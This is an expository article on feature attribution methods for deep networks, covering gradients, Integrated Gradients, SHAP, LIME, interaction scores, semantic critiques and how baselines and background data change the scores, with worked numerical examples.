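# The limits of feature attribution as an explanation of deep networks, and the levels of explanation proposed beyond it

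## What is feature attribution, and what is it meant to explain?

Feature attribution is a family of methods for explaining individual predictions of a machine-learning model by giving each feature of the input a number for its contribution to the output. The features may be the pixels of a photograph, the words of a message or the entries in a patient's record. Many researchers call these numbers feature importances, and call a heat map of them over an image a saliency map. Most of the interest has come from people who work with deep networks, which pass an input through many layers of non-linear calculation, because nobody can look at such a network's coefficients and tell why it made a prediction.

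Feature attribution is now a standard tool, but it has persistent critics. Some argue that the scores misrepresent what a network does, and others that they convey too little even when they are accurate. Both criticisms depend on what the scores measure, which varies across common methods.

### Scores for a single prediction

Feature attribution treats a trained network as a function f that takes n features, x = (x₁, …, xₙ), and returns a number, such as the probability of the label "fireboat" for a photograph. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) defines an attribution of f(x) as a vector (a₁, …, aₙ), where aᵢ is the contribution of xᵢ to the prediction relative to a baseline x′. The baseline is an input that represents the absence of the features, such as a black image for an object-recognition network or a vector of zeros for a text model. The definition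 includes a baseline because people assign blame to a cause by comparing the outcome with what they imagine would have happened without it.

Feature attribution is modeled on the way statisticians have long inspected linear models. If f(x) = w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ + b, the analyst multiplies each coefficient by the value of its feature and examines the products wᵢxᵢ, which sum exactly to the prediction minus the intercept b. The Unofficial Google Data Science Blog's *Attributing a deep network's prediction to its input features*, a plain account by the same team, presents attribution as an attempt to extend this inspection to deep networks.

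For a deep network, which has no single coefficient per feature, attribution can use the gradient instead. The partial derivative ∂f/∂xᵢ measures how fast the output f changes for small changes in xᵢ, and for a linear model it equals the coefficient wᵢ. Simonyan and colleagues used the gradient in 2013 to draw saliency maps for image classifiers. A common variant, gradient × input, scores each feature as xᵢ · ∂f/∂xᵢ, which equals wᵢxᵢ for a linear model.

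### Saturation

When a model is not linear, the gradient can fail badly, even with only two features. One example is the function f(x₁, x₂) = min(1, x₁ + x₂). It behaves like two smoke detectors wired to one alarm, where either can set the alarm off and the second adds nothing once the first has done so. The output is 1 at the input (1, 1) and 0 at the baseline (0, 0).

At (1, 1) the sum x₁ + x₂ is 2, which is above the cap of 1. A small change in either feature leaves the output unchanged, so the gradient is (0, 0), and multiplying it by the input still gives zero. Removing either feature alone also gives a score of zero, because f(0, 1) and f(1, 0) are both still 1. All three methods therefore score each feature at zero, even though the two features together raise the output from 0 to 1. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje,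 2017) uses a small network with this behaviour to criticise both gradient methods and methods that perturb single inputs.

This is called saturation. The function has flattened out by the time it reaches the input, and the gradient describes only the flat part. It also happens in real networks. The Google team tested Inception, an image classifier with 22 layers, on a photograph to which it gave a score of 0.999961 for "fireboat". The products of gradient and input, summed over the whole image, came to about 0.000046, so they accounted for almost none of the score. The pixels highlighted by the gradient lay below a bridge and seemed unrelated to the boat. When the team dimmed the photograph step by step towards black, the score stayed flat down to about a fifth of full brightness, then fell steeply at lower brightness.

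### Integrated Gradients

Sundararajan and colleagues' remedy is to collect the gradient along the whole route from the baseline to the input, instead of reading it only at the end. Their method, Integrated Gradients, follows the straight line between the two points:

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

Here α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. In practice, programs approximate the integral by averaging over 20 to 300 points on the line.

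In the two-feature example, the line from (0, 0) to (1, 1) consists of the points (α, α), where the function equals min(1, 2α). Each partial derivative is 1 when α is below ½ and 0 when α is above ½, where the function is flat. The integral for each feature is therefore ½. Multiplying by xᵢ − x′ᵢ = 1 leaves ½, so the attribution is (½, ½).

The two scores add up to 1, which is f(1, 1) − f(0, 0). Their sum is the integral of the function's rate of change along the line, and by the fundamental theorem of calculus this equals the difference between the function's values at the two ends. The scores therefore always add up to the difference between the model's output for the input and its output at the baseline, a property called completeness. Gradients lack this property, as the fireboat example shows. Completeness constrains only the total, so scores of (1, 0) or (5, −4) would also satisfy it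 in the two-feature example, and a method needs another basis for dividing the total between the features.

Researchers also require linearity, which means that if a model is a weighted sum of two others, a·f₁ + b·f₂, its attributions should be the same weighted sum of theirs. For example, if we add 3x₁ to the function above, the new term alone has scores of (3, 0), so the scores for the sum must be (3½, ½). Sundararajan and colleagues also ask that two features receive equal scores if they play identical roles in the model and have the same value as each other in the input and in the baseline. They prove that, among methods that integrate gradients along a single path, only the one that uses a straight line always meets this condition.

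### Shapley values and SHAP

A different route to the division of credit comes from cooperative game theory, where Lloyd Shapley asked in 1953 how the members of a team should split what they earn together. Let v(S) be the output when only the features in the set S are present. The Shapley value of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! · (v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S))

where the sum runs over every set S that leaves out i, and |S| is the number of features in it. The bracket on the right is what feature i adds when it joins the features already in S. The fraction is the probability that exactly those features come before i if all n arrive in random order. A Shapley value is thus a feature's marginal contribution averaged over all orders in which features can be added.

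Two features can be added in two orders. Adding x₁ first raises the output of min(1, x₁ + x₂) from 0 to 1, and adding x₂ then changes nothing. In the other order, x₂ contributes 1 and x₁ contributes 0. Each feature contributes ½ on average, so the Shapley values are (½, ½), the same as Integrated Gradients.

The two methods do not always agree. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of min(x₁, x₂) at the input (1, 3), again with a baseline of zeros. Along the straight line from the baseline to the input, x₁ is always the smaller of the two, so only x₁ has a non-zero gradient and Integrated Gradients gives (1, 0). The Shapley calculation switches the features from baseline to input one at a time. The output stays at 0 until both have been switched, so the second feature gets all the credit, and averaging over the two possible orders gives (½, ½). Sundararajan and colleagues concede that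 a preference for either answer seems somewhat subjective.

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, built SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) on this idea. Since most models cannot run with inputs missing, they define v(S) as the output one would expect on average knowing only the features in S. The scores then account for the distance from the model's average output to its output on this input. They also showed that several existing methods share one form, a constant plus one term for each feature that is present:

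g(z) = φ₀ + φ₁z₁ + … + φₙzₙ

Each zᵢ is 1 if the feature is present and 0 if it is absent. They prove that, once the meaning of "absent" is fixed, only Shapley values satisfy three conditions together. Local accuracy, which is completeness in this setting, requires g to match the model's output when every feature is present. Missingness requires an absent feature to have a score of zero. Consistency requires that a feature's score not fall if the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much as before, regardless of which other features are present. People often cite the theorem as a reason to trust SHAP, but it does not specify what "absent" should mean, and that choice can change the scores.

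Exact Shapley values take a lot of computation, because the number of feature sets doubles with each added feature. Sarpong and Commey (2026) put the practical limit at about 20 features in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of the mathematics of these methods. Even a small image of 100 by 100 pixels has 10,000 features. SHAP software therefore usually estimates the values from a sample of sets or uses shortcuts for particular kinds of model.

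### LIME and the methods that work through the layers

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, took an approach that needs neither gradients nor game theory. Their method, LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), fits a simple model to the complicated one in the neighbourhood of a single input. It first describes the input in units that a person can recognise, such as the presence or absence of each word, or of each patch of similar pixels in a picture. It then switches random selections of these units off, runs the model on every altered version and records the outputs. Finally it looks for the simple model g that minimises

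L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g)

The first term measures how badly g reproduces the outputs of f. The weights πₓ make altered versions count more the closer they are to the original. The second term penalizes complexity in g. Usually g is a linear model with a limited number of terms, and its coefficients are the scores.

LIME's coefficients depend heavily on the weights, as the smoke-detector function shows. Its outputs for the four on/off combinations of two features are 0, 1, 1 and 1. A linear fit that weights all four equally, with no penalty, gives each feature a coefficient of ½, but it predicts 1¼ at (1, 1), where the true output is 1. As the weights favour versions near (1, 1) more strongly, the coefficients shrink towards zero, which is the result the gradient gave. Lundberg and Lee showed that one choice of weights, without a penalty, makes the fit return Shapley values exactly. LIME's original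 weights are a rule of thumb and do not produce Shapley values.

Other methods work backwards through the network's layers. Layer-wise relevance propagation starts with the output score and redistributes it from each layer to the one before, keeping the total constant, until it reaches the input features. *Not Just a Black Box* (2016), an early paper on another method, DeepLIFT, showed that this procedure reduces to gradient × input when all the network's activations are piecewise linear, so it can have the same problem with saturation. DeepLIFT propagates differences from a reference input (its term for a baseline), and its scores add up to the difference in output. Grad-CAM is for convolutional networks, the usual kind for images. It takes the grids of activations in the last convolutional layer, weights each grid by the average gradient of the class score with respect to it, adds them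 up, and shows the positive part as a coarse heat map.

Convenience explains much of attribution's popularity. A gradient or DeepLIFT map takes a single backward pass through the network, and the Google team's notebook for Integrated Gradients had fewer than 70 lines of code. LIME and the general version of SHAP only need to run the model, so they work on almost any classifier, including one whose internals are secret. They can be slower, though. In 2016, LIME took around ten minutes to explain one Inception prediction, while explaining one from a forest of 1,000 decision trees took under three seconds on a laptop. Attributions are also easy to show to anyone, as a heat map on a photograph or a short bar chart of words.

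### What the scores are about

All these methods give local explanations, which concern one prediction. A global explanation describes the model's behaviour over all its inputs. Ribeiro and colleagues point out that a feature that matters greatly across a whole dataset may be irrelevant to a given prediction, and vice versa, so neither kind of explanation can be inferred from the other. They suggested showing users explanations of a varied set of predictions to give a sense of the model's overall behaviour. Other methods score features globally. SAGE, for example, applies the Shapley calculation to a model's overall performance to measure how much of it depends on each feature.

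An attribution also explains the model rather than the world. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a support vector machine, a simpler kind of model than a deep network, to sort newsgroup messages into "Christianity" and "Atheism". It classified 94% of held-out messages correctly, but LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re". "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were in the atheism group. The word has nothing to do with atheism, but an explanation that gives it a high score is still correct because the classifier did use it. Attribution is useful for debugging because it can reveal this kind of reliance on irrelevant features.

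An attribution score describes the network's calculation, but readers sometimes take it as a finding about the subject matter. If a network predicts heart disease and cholesterol gets a large positive score, that does not by itself show that a patient would be safer with lower cholesterol. Sarpong and Commey note that attributions answer such causal questions only under assumptions about how the data arose, which researchers rarely state.

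Feature attribution is also limited in what it can explain about the model itself, and for some methods this limit is deliberate. Sundararajan and colleagues require implementation invariance, which means that two networks that return the same output for every input must receive the same attributions, even if their internals differ. Gradients, Integrated Gradients and SHAP have this property. Sundararajan and colleagues show with a counterexample that DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation lack it, and *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) also records this, although Sarpong and Commey list both as having it in their standard forms. The requirement is reasonable if the aim is to share out credit for an output, but a method that meets it cannot, even in principle, distinguish two networks that reach the same answers by different internal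 steps.

### Fidelity, plausibility and richness

Fidelity, which many papers call faithfulness, is how closely an explanation matches what the model does. Ribeiro and colleagues accept that only a complete description of the model could be perfectly faithful, so they ask for fidelity near the input being explained. Plausibility is how reasonable the explanation looks to a reader. The newsgroup classifier shows that a faithful explanation can look unreasonable when the model itself is unsound. An explanation that is plausible but unfaithful is more dangerous, because a reader has no reason to question a heat map that highlights the right object.

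It is hard to test whether a saliency map shows what the network used without also testing whether the network used what a person would expect. Some researchers have checked maps by measuring how much of the score falls inside a box that a person has drawn around the object, but networks also use context. In one of Sundararajan and colleagues' images, of a cabbage butterfly on a leaf, Integrated Gradients highlights part of the leaf, and the network may well have used it. A map that highlighted only the butterfly would do better on the box test but might be less faithful to the network. More generally, they found that no empirical test they could think of could separate a fault in the attribution method from a fault in the model or an artefact of altering the data, so they argued from axioms instead.

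In a master's thesis, Ballestero Ribó compared Integrated Gradients, SHAP and IDG on a language model that detects hate speech. IDG scores phrases as well as single words. On single words, it was the least faithful of the three methods but scored best on plausibility. The comparison covers only one model and one task, but it shows that ranking methods by plausibility is no substitute for ranking them by faithfulness.

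Semantic richness is how much an explanation conveys in terms people understand, beyond the importance of each raw feature. In a lecture at the University of Washington, SHAP co-inventor Su-In Lee (2022) observed that pixel scores show where the important information in an image is, but not whether a region is important for its colour, texture, shape or something else. The Google team behind Integrated Gradients similarly acknowledged that the method does not explain the logic by which the network combines features.

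Botty Dimanov's Cambridge doctoral thesis, *Interpretable Deep Learning* (December 2020), combines the two complaints. It calls feature importance the most popular approach to interpretability, but hypothesises that it describes the complex behaviour of deep networks with too little fidelity and too little richness. To support the claim about fidelity, the thesis presents an attack that alters a trained network to show that a feature's apparent importance is not a reliable indicator of the model's fairness. To address the lack of richness, it sets out five levels of explanation and develops methods that explain predictions through concepts such as a wheel or a door. Dimanov holds that both fidelity and richness matter because different tasks, users and kinds of data call for different degrees of trust and understanding.

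The two criticisms are independent. A perfectly faithful set of pixel scores could still leave a doctor with no idea what the network had detected in a scan, and an explanation in fluent medical terms could misdescribe the network. The criticisms also require different evidence. Fidelity is a relation between an explanation and a network, so researchers can in principle test it without asking anyone's opinion. Whether an explanation is rich enough depends on who is reading it and what they need to find out.

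## What does an importance score leave out?

Even accurate importance scores don't show what the network detected in a highlighted patch or how the features work together. Some critics go further and argue that pixel scores cannot explain anything until someone works out what the network's internal parts mean.

### Where a network looks and what it detects

A two-pixel example illustrates Lee's point that a score does not show why a region matters. Suppose one network adds the pixels' brightness, f(p₁, p₂) = p₁ + p₂, and another measures their contrast, f(p₁, p₂) = |p₁ − p₂|. If p₁ is white (1) and p₂ is black (0), both networks return 1. With a black image as the baseline, Integrated Gradients and Shapley values give the scores (1, 0) for both networks. These scores are correct, but they don't show how each network would respond if p₂ also turned white. The brightness network's output would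 rise to 2, and the contrast network's would fall to 0. The plain gradient does distinguish the networks here, since it is (1, 1) for brightness and (1, −1) for contrast, but a map that shows only magnitudes loses this difference.

*Sparks of Explainability* (Fel, 2024), a doctoral thesis on vision models, points to the same gap. Fel developed new attribution methods, but in tests with real users, attributions helped people find biases in simple settings and were of little use in complex ones. He offers two possible explanations. Networks may need training to reason more as people do, or attributions may reveal too little, because they show *where* in an image the important evidence is but not *what* the network detects there. Fel pursues the second idea with concept-based methods.

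The poor results with users fit either hypothesis. If a network relies on patterns that no person would use, its heat maps will confuse people even if somebody also names the patterns. Fel found some evidence that the networks contribute to the confusion. When he trained them to imitate human explanations as well as to classify correctly, their accuracy went up. The two pixels show that the "what" is missing, but how much this omission contributes to users' confusion is uncertain. Users seem to fill the gap with guesses about parts of the object. Participants in *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020) mentioned legs and tails more often, and colour and background less often, when they saw saliency maps.

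### How features combine

When the inputs are 0 or 1, min(1, x₁ + x₂) equals 1 if either input is 1, while the product x₁·x₂ equals 1 only if both are. Both functions go from 0 at the baseline (0, 0) to 1 at the input (1, 1), and each feature gets a score of ½ in both cases.

For the safe, the partial derivative with respect to x₁ is x₂, which equals α at the point (α, α) on the line from the baseline to the input. Integrating α from 0 to 1 gives x₁ a score of ½, which is also its Shapley value. The alarm's features get the same scores. But removing one feature drops the safe's output to 0 and leaves the alarm's at 1, so the scores don't show whether a feature was necessary for the output.

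The Shapley value hides the difference because it averages over the two orders.

| At (1, 1), with baseline (0, 0) | Safe: x₁·x₂ | Alarm: min(1, x₁ + x₂) |
|---|---|---|
| What x₁ adds alone | 0 | 1 |
| What x₁ adds when x₂ is present | 1 | 0 |
| Shapley value of x₁ | ½ | ½ |
| Output without x₁ | 0 | 1 |

Some simpler scores do distinguish the alarm from the safe. The gradient, which was (0, 0) for the alarm, is (1, 1) for the safe, and removing one feature at a time gives the same numbers. But these scores add up to 0 for the alarm and 2 for the safe, although the output rose by 1 in both cases. A method that satisfies completeness has to divide any joint effect among the features, and *InstaSHAP* (2025) notes that the Shapley value splits each joint effect equally among the features involved. With many features, a single score combines shares of many joint effects. *Exactly Computing do-Shapley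 Values* (2026) therefore says that nobody can detect synergy or redundancy from individual Shapley values.

Features with similar scores can play different roles in real data too. Oh (2026), in *How do features act in an individual prediction?*, trained random forests (combinations of many decision trees) on four datasets about insurance charges, wine, house prices and bicycle hire, and labelled each feature's role in individual predictions. A feature is "amplified" if the other features strengthen its effect, as with the keys of the safe, and "redundant" if the others already supply the effect, as with the smoke detectors. Of the pairs of features whose SHAP values had the same sign and differed by at most 10%, 45% to 57% had different labels.

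That figure is rough. Oh kept only the 812 of 3,360 cases in which a feature had a noticeable effect and a reliable label, and the labels depend on the cutoff for a negligible effect. The models were also random forests, not deep networks. Still, the result is evidence that the safe and the alarm are more than a contrived pair.

### Scores for combinations

Defenders of attribution can answer that nothing restricts scores to single features. The basic interaction score for a pair is

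v({1, 2}) − v({1}) − v({2}) + v(∅)

where v(S) is again the output with only the features in S present, and ∅ is the empty set. The formula measures how much two features add together beyond the sum of what each adds alone. For the safe it gives 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1, and for the alarm 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1. The positive score reflects two features that need each other, and the negative score two features that duplicate each other.

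*The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index* (Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal, 2019) extends this idea by dividing the whole prediction among all sets of up to k features. With k = 2, each of the safe's keys scores 0 and the pair scores 1, while each of the alarm's detectors scores 1 and the pair scores −1. The scores for each function still add up to 1, as completeness requires, but they now distinguish the safe from the alarm.

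Scoring interactions between features greatly increases the number of terms in an explanation. A model with n features has n(n − 1)/2 pairs, which is 190 for 20 features and 49,995,000 for the 10,000 pixels of a small image. Triples of pixels number about 167 billion. An explanation that covered sets of every size would need 2ⁿ − 1 scores, or more than a million for 20 features. Analysts can reduce the count by treating patches of an image as the features, and *Faith-Shap* (2022) suggests that groups of pixels may be better units than single pixels. Oh finds the features that interact most with everything else and then computes pairs only among the top 12, which leaves 66 scores, still a lot to read for one prediction.

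Analysts who score only single features and pairs must also decide how to handle larger combinations. A safe that needs three keys can be written as x₁·x₂·x₃, evaluated at (1, 1, 1). No key or pair of keys has any effect without the rest, so the whole output is a three-way effect. The Shapley–Taylor index with k = 2 gives each pair ⅓ and each key 0. n-Shapley values, also limited to pairs, give each pair ½ and each key −⅙. Both sets of scores add up to 1, but the n-Shapley values are negative for keys that never lower the output. *Distributing Synergy Functions* (2023) shows that such methods differ in the rule they use to distribute a joint effect, so interaction scores bring back the problem of dividing credit at a higher level.

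Interaction scores can also coincide when the logic is opposite. Oh compares an "or" rule, where both features are high and either would have sufficed, with an "and" rule, where x₁ is high but has no effect because x₂ is low. If each feature is high in half of the background data, and v(S) averages over that data, the scores for the pair are

- "or": 1 − 1 − 1 + 0.75 = −0.25
- "and": 0 − 0.5 − 0 + 0.25 = −0.25

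The Shapley value of x₁ is also 0.125 in both cases. Only the score of x₂ differs. It is 0.125 for "or" and −0.375 for "and". When Oh classified the role of x₁ from only its own score and the pair's score, he never distinguished the two cases. When he also used the sum of all the other features' scores, overall accuracy rose from about 50% to between 88% and 91%. Shapley-type scores therefore contain much of the missing information, but a reader has to combine several of them by a suitable rule to recover it.

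### Does an explanation need semantics?

Interaction scores don't help with the problem of "what", because a pair of pixels means no more to a person than a single pixel does. Browne and Swift (2020) claim in *Semantics and explanation* that "there can be no explanation without semantics", where semantics is the relation between a sign and what it stands for. In their view, a hidden unit means "whiskers" to the extent that its activity reliably correlates with whiskers. They think no method of computation can make up for a lack of such meaning, which would rule out heat maps and every other explanation in terms of pixels.

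Their argument starts from counterfactual explanations, which describe how an input would have to change for the decision to change. For example, a bank might tell a customer that it refused her a loan on an income of £30,000 and would have granted it on £45,000. To find such an explanation, a program searches for the nearest input x′ that the model assigns to the desired class y′:

minimise d(x, x′) subject to f(x′) = y′

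Here d is some measure of distance. Since 2014, researchers have solved the same problem to make adversarial examples, which are inputs changed too slightly for a person to notice but enough to make a network confidently wrong. The same computation can therefore produce a useful sentence about income or scattered pixel changes that make no sense to a person.

Browne and Swift conclude that counterfactual explanations differ from adversarial images in meaning, because a customer knows what income is, whereas the redness of one pixel doesn't explain why a picture shows a building. Wachter and colleagues, who proposed counterfactual explanations for automated decisions, had blamed distance measures that spread tiny changes over many pixels. Browne and Swift reply that some attacks alter a single, visible pixel and still explain nothing. Wachter and colleagues had also argued that doctored images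 are not "possible worlds", but adversarial images can fool a network even after someone prints and photographs them. Browne and Swift think deep networks can be explained only by using meaningful inputs or by discovering meanings in the hidden layers. They are not sure that the hidden layers have such meanings, and mention a unit that responded to cats and foxes but also to cars.

The comparison does not establish that these are the only two ways. Loan models and image classifiers differ in more than the meaning of their inputs; they also differ in how erratically they respond to small changes. Augustin, Meinke and Hein (2020), in *Adversarial Robustness on In- and Out-Distribution Improves Explainability*, kept pixels as the inputs and changed the network. They trained classifiers to resist adversarial changes, then searched within a fixed distance of an image for the version that the classifier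 would most confidently place in another class. The search produced high-frequency noise with an ordinary network, but recognisable features of the new class with a robust one, although it did not use the meaning of any hidden unit. The method used no separate image generator, so the meaningful changes had to come from the classifier. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, the ordinary network's accuracy was 96.2% normally and zero under attack, while one robust network's was 93.5% and 70.5%.

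This does not help someone who needs an explanation of the ordinary network. Later work partly addresses this with diffusion models, which generate images by gradually removing noise. In *Diffusion Visual Counterfactual Explanations*, Augustin, Boreiko and colleagues (2022) produced realistic altered images for arbitrary classifiers of ImageNet, a large photograph collection, but still needed a robust model to guide the process. *Adversarial Counterfactual Visual Explanations* (2023) describes a way to filter adversarial changes through a diffusion model without modifying the classifier. In *From Visual Explanations to Counterfactual Explanations with Latent Diffusion*, Luu, Le and colleagues (2025) also do without the robust model. But a diffusion model has its own information about how cats and cars look, so some of the meaning in the finished picture may come from the diffusion model,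 and the classifier may have responded to something else.

Freiesleben (2020), in *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, disputes that counterfactuals and adversarial examples are the same thing. The model must get an input wrong for it to count as an adversarial example, but not for it to count as a counterfactual. A perfect classifier of handwritten digits would therefore have counterfactuals, such as a 3 redrawn until it really is a 9, but no adversarial examples. Adversarial examples can also occur when the inputs are meaningful. Freiesleben imagines a loan applicant who gets her loan by claiming two more pets than she has.

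In his own account, image searches usually end in adversarial examples because the training images cover only a tiny part of the space of possible images. The nearest input with a different label therefore tends to lie in a region without training data, where the network is unreliable. Browne and Swift are still right that the computations are closely related. In *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples*, Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues (2021) derive conditions under which popular methods for generating counterfactual explanations and adversarial examples are equivalent.

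It remains true that an explanation is useful to a person only if they can recognise something in it. An adversarial example is perfectly faithful, since the output would change as it indicates, but it gives most people nothing they can understand. This weaker claim leaves open whether the meaning comes from the inputs, the hidden units or a picture the viewer can read.

Defenders of attribution can accept this and reply that they never promised more. Sarpong and Commey describe attribution as the "narrow problem" of dividing one prediction among the input features, and explanation as a broader category that includes counterfactuals, examples, rules and concepts. On this view, a heat map is not defective because it omits what the network detected. This is a fair defence of the method, but readers can still mistake a heat map for the broader kind of explanation.

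### Checking what a highlighted region means

*Fixing confirmation bias in feature attribution methods via semantic match* (Cinà, Fernández-Llaneza and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a clinician who sees a heat map over fat deposits in a liver. The heat map alone does not support the conclusion that the network has learned to detect fatty liver, but the clinician may assume that it has because fatty liver is a known metabolic condition.

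The idea of semantic match comes from *Semantic Match* (Cinà, Röber and colleagues, 2023), an earlier paper by several of the same researchers. They use the term for agreement between what an explanation captures and what a person takes it to mean. When a heat map seems to show that the network recognised a dog's head, the match fails if an image without a dog's head produces the same map. It also fails if a nearly identical map accompanies an absurd label for the same photograph, as in an example they borrow from the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin.

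Their test starts with a hypothesis about the explanation, for instance that it highlights the animal's tail. The tester then checks whether every input with a similar explanation fits the hypothesis, and whether every input that fits the hypothesis has a similar explanation. The inputs don't need to share a label, so a heat map that highlights a panther's tail supports the hypothesis as well as one that highlights a dog's tail.

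The follow-up on confirmation bias uses two measurements to address these questions. The researchers pick a reference explanation that fits the hypothesis and compute the median distance of the other explanations from it. A small median means the explanations are consistent. They also compute the AUC, the probability that an explanation that fits the hypothesis is closer to the reference than one that does not. An AUC of 0.5 is chance, and 1 is perfect separation.

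In one experiment, a network judged with 91.5% accuracy whether a red shape was big or small compared with the other shapes in a picture. Only the red shape and the largest and smallest shapes determine the correct answer, but together they usually received less than half of the total SHAP contribution. The researchers concluded that the network relied on spurious correlations. They also trained one language model on questions whose answers were always in the first sentence of a passage, and another on questions whose answers were spread throughout. The first sentence often received around half of the contribution in the first model, but in most cases only around a tenth in the second.

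These tests guard against wishful interpretation, but most of them do not show what the network detects. Their hypotheses about images and text concern only where the score falls, measured as the share inside a box or a sentence. A network that counted red pixels and one that traced the outline of the red shape could both pass. The method also assumes that the attributions are reasonably faithful, as the researchers acknowledge. If SHAP's estimates of the pixels' contributions were wrong, the low share for the three shapes would be weak evidence of spurious correlations.

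For tabular data, *Semantic Match* offers a more direct defence, arguing that critics have generalised a problem specific to images and similar data, where single features have no meaning of their own. If systolic blood pressure gets the highest score in a hospital's risk model, a trained clinician knows what that feature means and can judge whether the score makes sense for the patient. Browne and Swift could agree, since they use income as an example of a meaningful input. Words and time series fall between images and tabular data because their meaning depends partly on context. Even a well-defined measurement means little to a user without the right training.

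Even when features have familiar names, a separate score for each one does not show how they combine. In a model of medical insurance charges, Oh found that smoking had a large effect by itself, plus an interaction effect that changed sign at a body-mass index of 30. A single score for smoking does not show that its effect on the charge depends on the customer's body-mass index.

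## Why do attributions depend on choices about the data and the baseline?

An importance score depends on the model, the input and the analyst's choice of baseline, background data and, often, number of random samples. These choices can reverse the ranking of the features. Some of the resulting differences are errors that more computation removes. Others arise because the choices change what the scores measure, so several conflicting sets of scores can all be correct.

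### The baseline

Integrated Gradients multiplies each pixel's average gradient along the path from baseline to input by xᵢ − x′ᵢ, the difference between the pixel's input and baseline values. A pixel with the same value in both, such as a black pixel when the baseline is black, therefore scores zero however much the network relies on it.

A row of five pixels is enough to show the effect. Let the picture be a black beetle on white ground, (1, 1, 0, 1, 1), and let the network measure how much darker the centre is than its surroundings:

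f(x) = (x₁ + x₂ + x₄ + x₅)/4 − x₃

The output is 1. Since f is linear, each pixel's score is its coefficient times its difference from the baseline. The blurred baseline in the table replaces each pixel with the mean of itself and its immediate neighbours, which gives (1, ⅔, ⅔, ⅔, 1).

| Baseline | Output at the baseline | Integrated Gradients scores |
|---|---|---|
| Black (all 0) | 0 | ¼, ¼, 0, ¼, ¼ |
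| White (all 1) | 0 | 0, 0, 1, 0, 0 |
| Average grey (all ½) | 0 | ⅛, ⅛, ½, ⅛, ⅛ |
| Blurred | ⅙ | 0, 1/12, ⅔, 1/12, 0 |

With the black baseline, all the credit goes to the ground, and with the white one it all goes to the beetle. With the blurred baseline, the two end pixels get no credit because blurring leaves the inside of a uniform area unchanged, even though the network uses them exactly as much as the pixels next to them. The scores for the blurred baseline add up to ⅚ because the network already returns ⅙ for the blurred picture.

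Every row is correct, because each explains why the network returned 1 instead of its output for that row's baseline. Sarpong and Commey accordingly treat dependence on the baseline as a fault only if a researcher fails to state the baseline or presents the scores as the only possible ones. They consider a baseline of zeros almost always wrong for images and prefer a blurred or average image. The beetle example supports their objection to a black baseline, but blurring has a weakness too. If a network recognised beaches by a wide expanse of smooth sand, a blurred baseline would give most of the sand a score near zero.

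The baseline can also change a score's sign. A pixel with a coefficient of 1 and a brightness of 0.3 scores 0.3 against a black baseline and −0.2 against an average brightness of 0.5. Some analysts average the scores over many baselines from the training data instead of relying on a single image, but they still have to decide which data to use.

SHAP scores also depend on the background data. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a model that multiplies independent features, each with a mean of 0. The expected output is 0 unless every feature is fixed at its input value, so the features share the output equally, whatever their sizes. For x₁·x₂ at (2, 10), the scores are (10, 10). If both features had a mean of 1 in the background data, the scores would be (5½, 13½), and x₂ would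 seem far more important than x₁, though the model and the input are the same.

Kumar and colleagues also question whether people want the usual comparison. SHAP measures each prediction against the model's average output, which may not match any real case. If a lender's model returns 1 for "approve" and 0 for "refuse", its average might be 0.7, which no applicant receives. A refused applicant would probably prefer a comparison with successful applicants. An analyst can provide this by using only successful applicants as the background, which changes the scores.

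### Correlated features

To calculate SHAP scores, a program has to fill in values for the absent features. It can draw them from their marginal distribution, which ignores the features that are present, or from their conditional distribution, which takes those features into account. If a person's height is known to be 1.95 metres, the marginal method fills in the weight of anyone in the data, while the conditional method uses the weight of someone equally tall. The two methods agree when the features are independent.

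They differ sharply when one feature duplicates another. Let f(x₁, x₂) = x₁, and suppose x₂ always equals x₁ in the data. Both features have a mean of 0 and equal 1 in the case to be explained.

| Features present | Expected output, marginal | Expected output, conditional |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| x₁ | 1 | 1 |
| x₂ | 0 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |
| **SHAP scores** | **(1, 0)** | **(½, ½)** |

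The two calculations differ only in the row for x₂. The marginal calculation fills in x₁ without using the value of x₂, so the expected output stays at 0. In the conditional calculation, x₂ = 1 implies x₁ = 1, so the output must be 1.

The marginal scores correctly reflect that the function never uses x₂ and would return the same output if x₂ alone changed. Knowing x₂ is still enough to predict the output perfectly, and the conditional scores correctly reflect this. Such predictive relationships matter to an auditor who suspects that a lender's model uses postcode as a stand-in for race. If the function doesn't use race, the marginal score for race is zero, however closely race tracks postcode.

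*Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) defends the marginal calculation using Judea Pearl's distinction between observing a variable's value and intervening to set it. Observing x₂ = 1 tells us about x₁, but setting x₂ to 1 changes neither x₁ nor the output. Mukund Sundararajan and Amir Najmi also object that conditional scores can credit a feature the model never uses.

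SHAP's definition uses the conditional expectation, but KernelSHAP, Lundberg and Lee's general-purpose program, approximates it by filling in absent features from the marginal distribution. In the example above, KernelSHAP would return (1, 0) where the definition requires (½, ½). Janzing and colleagues think that the approximation is conceptually better than the definition, and that it was a mistake for researchers to try to "improve" SHAP by estimating the conditional expectations more accurately.

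A serious weakness of marginal scores, however, is that they depend on the model's outputs for impossible inputs. Kumar and colleagues describe a dataset whose third column is always the product of the first two. When the program fills in that column independently, it runs the model on combinations that cannot occur and were not in the training data. *Explaining the Model and Feature Dependencies by Decomposition of the Shapley Value* (2023) adds that such inputs allow a dishonest developer to manipulate the explanations, which is a problem for audits.

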